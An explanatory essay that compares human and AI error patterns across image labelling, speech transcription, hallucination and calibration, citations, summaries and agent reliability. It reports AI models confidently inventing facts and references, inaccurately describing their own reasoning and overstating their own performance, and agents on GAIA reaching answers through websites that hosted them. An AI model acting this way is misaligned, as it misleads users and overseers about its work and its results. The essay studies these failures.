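ImageNet is another example of how reference answers can bias a test. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that the people who checked the original labels saw one proposed label for an image and confirmed or rejected it, rather than naming what the image contained. A photograph of a desk with a laptop on it could therefore be labelled "desk", and someone who answered "laptop" would be marked wrong.

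Some ImageNet images have more than one valid label but only one official label, which probably helped the software. ImageNet's makers built the test images by the same procedure as the 1.2 million training images, so a program could learn patterns in the labelling, such as which of two objects usually supplied the label. A person looking at the photograph has no way to know those patterns. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a relabelling of 20,000 of the 50,000 validation images, in which roughly 20% had more than one valid label.

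Several groups tried to correct the labels. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people assessed every proposed label for an image, and a statistical method combined their votes, giving less weight to people who seemed to make more errors. An answer counted as right if it matched any of the accepted labels. The researchers dropped 3,163 of the 50,000 images because none of their proposed labels were accepted.

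To compare people and models more fairly, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had trained people relabel 40,000 images so that several answers could be right. Five trained people then took the full test with all 1,000 categories. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of objects, people were 4% more accurate than the best model on the original images and 10% more accurate on ImageNetV2, a newer set that imitates the original. People did equally well on both sets, while every model did worse on the newer one. Shankar and colleagues concluded that direct comparisons may overstate model performance. The new labels also came from people, so they may lean slightly towards human answers, but that wouldn't explain why only the models got worse on new photographs.

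Bad reference answers can lower machines' scores too. By 2022 the best models scored above 97% on the relabelled images. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed their remaining mistakes and found that nearly half of these supposed mistakes were valid answers that the labels had missed. Yet 40% of the models' mistakes were obviously wrong to human reviewers, so even a very accurate model could make errors that a person would not.

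### Counting the mistakes that both sides share

Error consistency, usually written κ (kappa), measures how much more often two decision makers are both right or both wrong on the same cases than their accuracies would produce by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann adapted it in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) from a statistic that psychologists use to check whether two raters agree.

Suppose two judges have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂. If their errors are independent, the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong should be

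expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Kappa compares this with the agreement that the test actually finds:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two judges each get 900 of 1,000 cases right, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each judge makes 100 errors, and by chance they should share 10 of them. The table shows how kappa changes with the number of errors they actually share.

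| Errors in common | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1 |

All four rows have the same two error rates. With 40 shared errors, the judges agree on 88% of the cases, but (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) gives 0.33. Raw agreement is high because both judges are usually right.

Small tests make kappa unreliable. If two judges each made 10 errors on the same 100 cases, by chance they would share one error on average, but they would share three or more about 6% of the time. Sharing three gives a kappa of 0.22. Accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. If one judge is right 75% of the time and the other 54%, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 21% of cases, so their kappa cannot exceed about 0.56.

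Across 258 ImageNet images, GoogLeNet and the second of the two people who took the test were both right on 219 and both wrong on 7. Only the person was right on 8, and only GoogLeNet was right on 24, which gives a kappa of about 0.25. The person made 31 errors and GoogLeNet made 15, so by chance they would have shared about 2 errors rather than 7.

### When the cases are hard for everyone

Two judges can have a kappa above zero without working in the same way. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases in the example are blurred scans. Each judge gets 62 of the blurred cases and 38 of the 900 clear ones wrong, and otherwise their errors are independent. They would share about 38 errors on the blurred scans and one or two on the clear ones, or about 40 in all. Kappa would again be 0.33, though the judges have nothing in common except trouble with blurred scans. Geirhos and colleagues accept that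 similar errors don't prove a shared strategy, although two decision makers with the same strategy should make similar errors.

Transcription errors show the same ambiguity. Stolcke and Droppo compared the word error rates of Microsoft's software and human transcribers for each speaker. They found a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, which they attributed to features of the speech that cause difficulty for both people and machines, such as the speaker, the topic or the phone line. These correlations are also coarser than kappa because they compare error rates by speaker, not by word. A person and a program could both do badly on a mumbling speaker but get different words wrong.

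IBM researchers had suggested that speech recognition software did well on the Switchboard test because 36 of the 40 test speakers also appeared in its training data. The software did have a higher error rate on the four new speakers, 7.5% against 5.9% for the others. But human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap, 7.7% against 6.0%. The four new speakers were probably harder to understand, although four are too few to rule out some benefit from the training data.

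The kinds of error were similar as well. People and the software both mostly confused, dropped or added short words such as "a", "and" and "it". The one clear exception was that the software often mistook a hesitation such as "uh" for an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh". People rarely do this, probably because a speaker uses the first to keep the floor and the second to leave it to the other person. At a conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of transcripts and asked them which came from a person. The visitors got 188 of 353 right, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

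### Where image recognition differs from human sight

Researchers can account for hard cases by also measuring kappa between pairs of people. If people share many errors with each other but few with a machine, different cases must be hard for the machine. Even two people won't reach a kappa of 1, because everyone makes some errors at random.

Geirhos and colleagues ran this comparison with 16 convolutional neural networks, the dominant type in image recognition at the time. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Besides ordinary photographs, the tests used line drawings, silhouettes and "cue conflict" pictures, which have the shape of one object and the texture of another. Ten people took part in each of the three tests that didn't use ordinary photographs.

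People's errors were consistent with each other well beyond chance, but on line drawings and cue conflict pictures, the networks' consistency with people was close to zero. In one comparison, kappa was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Kappa with people was 0.066 for CORnet-S, which its designers built to imitate the primate visual system, and 0.080 for AlexNet, from 2012. But CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with each other, so they failed on much the same pictures despite their different designs.

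More accurate networks made errors more like people's on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue conflict pictures. On ordinary photographs, their errors tended to be less like people's, although the human data there came from only two people. The tests are also artificial. People see each picture for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to study it, and few real tasks involve a cat with the skin of an elephant. Those choices were deliberate, since both people and networks make too few errors on clear photographs to compare. But we can't infer from a near-zero kappa on odd pictures how often people and networks would fail together on ordinary ones.

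*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* repeated the comparison in 2026 with 31 models and 14 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and reduced contrast. It divided each model's consistency with people by people's consistency with each other, to allow for distortions that make everyone's errors less predictable. The paper describes agreement between people as "a ceiling that no model approaches". Models trained on pictures together with text came closest. Accuracy was again a poor guide to how human-like a model's errors were. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, were often more accurate than convolutional networks, but their errors on mildly distorted pictures were less human-like. On severely distorted pictures the transformers' errors were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' consistency with people fell to nearly zero under some distortions.

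Kappa depends only on whether each answer was right, so two people who both misjudge a cat count as agreeing even if one says dog and the other says chair. The 2026 researchers therefore also measured how often two judges gave the same wrong answer. On mildly distorted pictures, several models came close to the human level by this measure, which suggests that some features mislead both people and machines. When contrast was very low, people agreed strongly on which pictures they could recognise but gave different wrong answers for the rest. The researchers left out the most extreme distortions because people could only guess, and guesses don't show how a person sees.

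None of the 31 models is a current general-purpose system. They are older models built for images, so the gap may be smaller today.

### People and newer models on the same photographs

Tan and colleagues used recent general-purpose models in their study of fake evidence. For the 999 pictures that at least one volunteer and all four models had judged, they calculated how strongly correct answers correlated between models and between people and models. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model.

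These are Pearson correlations, not kappas. For two judges who are each either right or wrong on every case, the Pearson correlation is phi, the measure of error correlation. Phi equals kappa when both judges have the same error rate. When their error rates differ and kappa is positive, phi is somewhat higher.

The gap between the two ranges is large but hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues don't report the correlation between one person and another, so there is no human ceiling to compare with. Each picture also had only about 2.6 human judgements on average, so luck has a large effect on whether "people" got a picture right, which lowers the correlation with anything else. Two volunteers might not have matched each other much better than they matched GPT-5.1.

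The earlier table partly explains the high correlations among the models. All four were right on every real picture and tended to label uncertain cases as real. Two systems that called every picture real would be perfectly correlated even if neither used any information from the pictures. Whatever the cause, a second model adds little protection. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 9.9% if their errors had been independent.

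The reasons people gave show that some of the difference is real. One fake image showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A volunteer judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way. All four models called it real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1's explanation mentioned the natural lighting and textures. The volunteer considered whether the scene made sense, but the models seem to have judged only how it looked.

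Everyday experience can also mislead people. The volunteers called 51.3% of the real receipts fake, often because the paper was creased or warped, as receipts usually are. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 90% of all the pictures in that category, real and fake.

People and models make different mistakes, so a team of both could catch more of them. On 18.8% of the pictures, people were right and most of the models were wrong, and on 10.4% the models were right and most of the people were wrong. Both were wrong on another 15.2%, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have failed there.

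## Does AI state falsehoods more confidently than people do?

All four AI models that judged the fake photograph of burnt toast called it real with high confidence. An insurer has less reason to check a confident answer than a hesitant one. Readers likewise have less reason to check a confident fabrication, whether it is an AI hallucination or an unsupported claim that a person presents as fact.

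Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. A well-calibrated speaker can be wrong often, but listeners can judge from the stated confidence how likely a statement is to be wrong.

### Why language models fabricate

In May 2025, OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers use the example in the research paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which attributes fabrication to the two stages of a model's training.

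In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a vast amount of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. Since birthdays follow no pattern, a model can reproduce Einstein's only because it appears many times in the training text. For someone whose birthday appears nowhere in that text, the model can only guess a date, which will almost certainly be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical bound. Imagine a sorting task in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that, for a well-calibrated model and questions with many possible wrong answers, roughly

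rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

For facts that follow no pattern and do not appear in the training text, the sorting is wrong half the time. The bound then implies that nearly every statement the model makes about such facts will be false.

Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a training text, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without the option of answering "I don't know". Both results assume an error-free training text, so models trained on real text should make more errors.

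None of this makes fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never fabricate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else. Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce fabrication, but it persists.

### A scoring rule that makes abstention pay

Kalai and colleagues blame AI models' confident falsehoods on the tests used to evaluate them. Nine of the ten popular AI tests they examined gave credit only for right answers, so "I don't know" scored the same as a falsehood. Under that rule, a blind guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of about 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. A developer who wants a high score should therefore want a model that always guesses.

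OpenAI reports that on its test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranking the models by right answers alone puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. Someone whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

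*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, set *t* = *c*/(1 + *c*) and solve for the penalty:

*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

| Confidence needed (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for someone 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
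| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the instructions of the main AI tests, so that a model can adjust to it.

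They argue from incentives and did not train two models under different scoring rules to see which fabricated more. Developers can also train against guessing even when public tests reward it. But if the argument is right, how much a model guesses should depend heavily on its developer's choices, and it does seem to.

### What a 59% hallucination rate means

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in subjects that include law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

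wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon 4%, the lowest of all the models on the test.

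The 59% is a share of the questions a system did not get right, not of all its answers. If two systems each get 700 of 1,000 questions right, and one has a rate of 59% and the other 4%, those rates apply only to the remaining 300 questions. For simplicity, the table treats partial answers as abstentions.

| | 59% rate | 4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 177 | 12 |
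| Abstentions | 123 | 288 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 17.7% | 1.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 20.2% | 1.7% |

An answer from the first system has about a one in five chance of being false, compared with about one in sixty for the second. A test that counted only right answers would give both systems the same score.

Real models differ in how much they know as well. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, as its description suggests, then

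net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Opus 5.5 scores 48 out of 100 and Carbon 54. That works out to Opus 5.5 answering about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% wrongly, and Carbon answering about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Opus 5.5 can recall more facts, but it also gives more wrong answers. The score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is the right penalty for a user who needs to be 50% sure (*t* = 0.5). A user who needs to be 90% sure would penalize wrong answers more heavily and so prefer Carbon by a wider margin.

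The rate has fallen from a very high level. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% on the current version does not show that OpenAI's models got worse. When the test came out in November 2025, according to Artificial Analysis, even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. Incentives are also changing slightly. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, the firm's overall ranking of models now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to not guessing.

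A high rate doesn't by itself prove bad calibration. The first system in the table gets about 80% of its answers right, and if it said "I'm about 80% sure" each time, it would be as well calibrated as the weather forecaster. The test counts guesses but doesn't score how confident they sound. It also has no published human baseline, so evidence about people has to come from elsewhere.

### How sure people are when they are wrong

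In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had people answer general-knowledge questions and give the odds that each answer was right. When people put the odds at 100 to 1 in their favour, they were right only about 73% of the time. Some were willing to bet money on their odds.

Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when they drew questions at random from a whole category, such as comparisons between German cities, instead of picking tricky ones. People who get quick feedback can also be very well calibrated, as Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in 1977 with American weather forecasters.

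Language models do no better when tested on their own confidence. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that models rarely expressed doubt unless asked, and that when asked, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. That figure can't be compared directly with Fischhoff's 27%, because the questions were different and hard questions make anyone look overconfident.

In 2025, Trent Cash and colleagues compared people and language models more directly by having them estimate their own scores before and after tasks such as trivia quizzes and naming hand-drawn sketches. Both were too optimistic beforehand. Afterwards, people tended to lower their estimates towards their real scores, but the models generally did not. On average, Google's Gemini correctly named fewer than one of 20 sketches, then estimated that it had named about 14. The models are old now, but noticing afterwards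 that something went badly would also matter for AI agents that report whether they have finished a task.

People also remember things that never happened. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell (1995) gave 24 people short accounts of four childhood events collected from relatives, one of them an invented story about getting lost in a shopping mall. Seven of the 24 said they remembered the invented event, fully or in part. A larger replication by Gillian Murphy and colleagues in 2023 found a rate of 35%. These people were sincere, and some added details of their own. But in the original study they described the false event in fewer words than the true ones and rated the memory as less clear, which gave a careful listener some evidence that it was false.

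People give less warning that they may be wrong when they explain their own choices. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. They noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had never made, sometimes citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had.

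Language models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Both people and AI systems can invent reasons, so their accounts of their own reasoning aren't good evidence of how they reached an answer.

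### Wrong references

Citations offer a better comparison, because anyone can look up the source. In 2015 Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge pooled 28 studies that had checked citations in medical journals against the works cited. About 25% of the citations misreported the source in some way, and about 12% did so seriously. In their larger 2025 review, the error rate was about 17%, and roughly half of those errors were serious. People wrote nearly all of these articles, which had passed peer review.

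Early chatbots did worse, and in a different way, by inventing references. William Walters and Esther Wilder reported in 2023 that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that didn't exist. Rates in finished writing are far lower. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, said it had found about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is about 1% of the papers and, if each has 40 references, about one reference in 2,000.

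These figures don't show that AI-assisted authors are hundreds of times more careful than medical researchers. GPTZero looked for references that don't exist, while Jergas and Baethge counted real works that didn't support the claim. Nobody knows how many NeurIPS authors used AI for their references, and authors may have removed many invented ones before submitting.

The problem is bigger in courts, or at least more visible. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 American court cases with AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, lawyers who submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations faced sanctions of more than $110,000. The article is not a strong source, since Artificial Analysis puts the hallucination rate of the model in its title at 11%, not 4.2%. The count also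 has no denominator, so the rise may partly reflect wider use of AI and more checking by judges.

People can also cite works that don't exist. In 2017 Anne-Wil Harzing described a nonexistent paper called "The art of writing a scientific article", which nearly 400 publications had cited. It was a sample reference in a publisher's instructions to authors, and some authors had apparently left it in or copied it from others. This was an oversight that repeated one reference, whereas a language model can write a new one to fit the argument, with plausible authors, a year and page numbers.

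An invented reference is easier to detect than a misused one, because searching for it takes a minute and doesn't require reading the source. Invented references still get through because readers take full details as a sign that the writer looked the work up, which is usually true when the writer is a person.

### Who fabricates more when summarising?

Summaries allow a closer comparison between people and models because both work from the same document. Some earlier studies found that models fabricated less than people. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested this in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) by comparing existing human summaries of novels, research papers, news reports, scientific talks and EU laws with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four automated methods split each summary into claims and checked each claim against the source document and the web.

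People's average scores, which are roughly the share of claims with support, were 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models'. Liu and colleagues then repeated the check using only the source document, as earlier studies had usually done. People still scored about 0.06 higher on four of the five sets. On the fifth, in which writers had turned research papers into news articles, people scored 0.689 and the models averaged 0.741.

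The reversal comes from how the source-only rule treats background knowledge. A science journalist may explain what a protein does although the paper never mentions it, and the rule counts that as fabrication even if it is true. The models were penalized less because they kept closer to the paper. Whether the rule is unfair depends on the job. Background helps a lay reader, but a lawyer who wants to know what a contract contains would count any addition as an error.

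The wider check may be biased towards people, though, because the human summaries were public and a web search could have found the same text and counted it as support for itself. That can't explain the lead people kept on four sets without the web. Liu and colleagues also had 81 recruits write new summaries without AI, and human judges rated these more faithful to the source than the models' summaries, by a wider margin than for the published human summaries.

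The judges in the main comparison found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent than the human ones. The models were somewhat less accurate but read more smoothly, which is a problem for readers who take polish as a sign of care. When Liu and colleagues had the five models write an abstract of their own paper, they found eight errors, at least one from each model. Claude named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters and counted eight language measures instead of seven. For one method, Qwen gave a range of results that appears nowhere in the paper.

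Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found that AI errors were often subtler than invented facts. They asked three AI tools questions about up to 300 documents on the proposed American ban of TikTok. Of the 40 answers, 30% contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that attaches citations to its answers. Most of the errors were overstatements, such as presenting a senator's opinion as fact or describing a document's intended audience without evidence. The percentages are rough because the study covered one topic and one person marked all the answers. But these errors look a lot like the misreported sources in medical journals.

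### The errors that models rarely make

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023 by type of factual error. The largest group, 57, were wrong names of people, places or organisations. Another 49 were everyday writing mistakes. In 23 of these, the writer had picked the wrong one of several characters that sound the same. In 15, a figure had the wrong number of digits (2 tons for 20,000 tons), and in 11 the unit or period was wrong, such as a price per barrel that should have been per gallon.

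Iwamoto and colleagues then looked for the same three kinds of error in 620 false answers from two collections used to study AI fabrication, and found one. The three kinds made up 21% of the human errors and 0.2% of the AI errors. Most of these human errors are probably typing slips, which a model can't make because it doesn't type.

The gap is probably real but smaller than these numbers suggest. The AI answers came from older models and were replies to questions, not news articles, and 375 of them came from a collection in which researchers had deliberately induced the errors. The newspaper's corrections include only errors that its editors missed and someone later noticed.

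Models and people do share one kind of error, replacing a name with another of the same type. Models named the wrong former prime minister of Japan, and reporters wrote Washington State instead of Oregon. Such errors are hard to spot because the sentence still makes sense.

### Amodei's remark

At a press briefing in May 2025, Dario Amodei said he suspected that AI models "hallucinate less than humans" and in more surprising ways, but that the comparison depends on how you measure it. He also accepted that the confidence with which models present falsehoods might be a problem.

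The first half of Amodei's remark is unproven, and the evidence on summaries is against it. Liu and colleagues tested five models about a year newer than those he was talking about, and careful human writers still made fewer unsupported claims. His examples of human error were broadcasters and politicians, however, and a person talking from memory is much easier to beat than an editor with the document open. Models may well fabricate less than people do in ordinary conversation, but there is no good count of how often people do.

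The second half is right about some cases and wrong about many. A court filing full of cases that never happened is surprising, but the wrong statistic in Claude's abstract and the wrong prime minister are not, because they are what a reader would expect to find there. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". A person who gives an exact date has usually checked it or remembers it well, while someone who is guessing tends to be vague. Readers can't rely on that difference when a model guesses in exact dates.

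Readers don't easily adjust. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people assess chatbot answers over three rounds. They found that as the tasks became denser, the assessors relied more on surface features and let well-written errors pass. Asking the same question again, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, sometimes helps more than reading closely. DeepSeek-V3's three different answers about one person's birthday immediately revealed the fabrication.

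Confident answers are also more trustworthy from some models than from others. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are asked for an obscure fact that neither can recall, Astra will give a false answer more than half the time, and Argon will almost always decline or answer only in part.

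## Can people foresee where an AI system will fail?

An AI system that gives no warning of its errors can still be safe to use if people know in advance which tasks it will get wrong. Imagine two AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a booking system). Each succeeds, on average, on 80% of the same 100 tasks. The steady agent always fails the same 20 tasks, while the erratic agent has a one-in-five chance of failing each task.

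Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time on a set of 100 tasks. The steady agent always fails the same 20 tasks, while the erratic agent has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any task. Once the steady agent's owner has found the 20 tasks it fails, a person can do those and the agent can do the other 80 without a mistake. The erratic agent's owner can't make such a list. If the erratic agent attempts every task five times, it will succeed all five times on only about 33 of the 100 tasks on average (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

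The erratic agent would be more accurate if someone asked it each question five times and took the majority answer, as Schneier and Sanders suggest. At least three of the five answers would be right on about 94% of questions, while the steady agent would stay at 80%. But this costs five times as much, and it doesn't work for tasks that change something, such as issuing a refund.

### Running the same task five times

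Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how real agents behave when they repeat a task. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time. Robustness is how well it performs when tools break, data formats change or instructions are reworded. Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

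Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where they could, the team switched off the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random, but the results still varied.

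In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported on 14 models from the study's first version, in February 2026. Outcome consistency, which measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task, ranged from 30% to 75%.

The formula behind those figures contained a mistake, which four readers independently pointed out. The researchers had wanted a sliding scale, but the formula scored a task 1 if all five runs ended the same way and 0 otherwise. The figures of 30% to 75% are therefore the shares of tasks on which an agent either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five.

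The final version of the study uses a simpler formula. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Successes in five runs | Score in February | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The score measures agreement between runs. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the chance that two independent runs end the same way is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives (2*p* − 1)², so the score is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for an agent that always gets the same result, even if that result is failure.

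The steady agent scores 1 overall. The erratic agent would score 0.36 with unlimited runs of each task, but it scores about 0.49 over five runs because a short series of runs often gives the same result every time by luck. Even an agent that tossed a coin on every task would score about 0.2 over five runs.

### Newer scores

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website by the same group, lists corrected scores for 15 agents, including some built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, that means two runs of the same task ended differently between 8% and 28% of the time.

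One agent on the tracker has an accuracy of 80%, like the two imaginary agents, and an outcome consistency of 0.85, which is much closer to the steady agent's 1 than to the erratic agent's 0.49. Most of its failures are on the same tasks, so a list of those tasks would be useful.

An agent's own confidence is little help in predicting which tasks it will fail. The researchers asked agents how confident they were after each task, then calculated how often an agent gave a higher rating to a task it had completed than to one it had failed. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The agent with 80% accuracy scored 0.54, and the best of the 15 scored 0.75. Calibration has improved more than this ability to tell successes from failures. But an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports being 80% sure is perfectly calibrated, and its owner still can't tell which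 fifth of its work to check.

The scores also depend on the kind of work. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model scored 62.8% for accuracy and 0.61 for combined consistency on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. The combined consistency score also covers whether the agent took similar steps and used similar amounts of computing each time.

*Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) tested twelve models three times each as tools for automating assessment. Several made no errors on the runs they finished but failed to finish at least one. A buyer who tried such a model only once could easily have ranked it among the best.

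### Reasons for doubt, and the missing people

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, partly because their choice of measures is somewhat subjective, although they settled it before running the experiments. Reliability may also be improving more slowly than accuracy without being slow in absolute terms. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. The researchers doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

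Their other doubt, which seems the most serious, is that the pattern of failures may stop mattering if accuracy gets high enough. An erratic agent with 99% accuracy would succeed all five times on about 95 of 100 tasks, so it would be hard to tell from a steady one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable errors become tolerable. The accuracy needed depends on how much harm each error does. Most offices could accept a 1% chance of misfiling a document, but not of deleting a database.

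The tracker also doesn't include models released in the autumn of 2026, and the study used only one set of tools per benchmark. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that agents could reach the GAIA answers, in some cases by going straight to a website that hosted them. The researchers have since closed these loopholes.

The study tested no people, so it can't show whether an agent that succeeds on three attempts out of five is less consistent than an employee would be. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists a human score of 92% on GAIA's 2023 release, but that score measures accuracy rather than consistency. A person with that accuracy would be expected to score at least 0.76 for outcome consistency over five runs, even if their failures were completely random. But a person would remember the task from the first attempt, so the test would have to be different. People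 do vary from day to day, as the software developers in *Noise* did, but nobody knows how that compares with an agent's variation on the same job.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

A list of known failures only helps with tasks that come up again. For a new task, people have to guess from what they have seen the system do. Kandul et al. (2023) regard the ability to foresee an AI's output as essential for human control, because people can then catch mistakes before they do damage.

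In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 subjects and types of puzzle. For most pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one changed nobody's estimate for the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where it was likely to.

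People revised their estimates in patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. On random pairs of questions, the predicted chance that someone would change their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People doubted the AI system on a hard question after it failed an easy one, but seeing it succeed on an easy question had little effect on their expectations.

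These habits can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might give the first model only arithmetic and get no errors. If the user decides that the second model is good at maths and divides the work evenly between the three topics, a third of its answers will be wrong.

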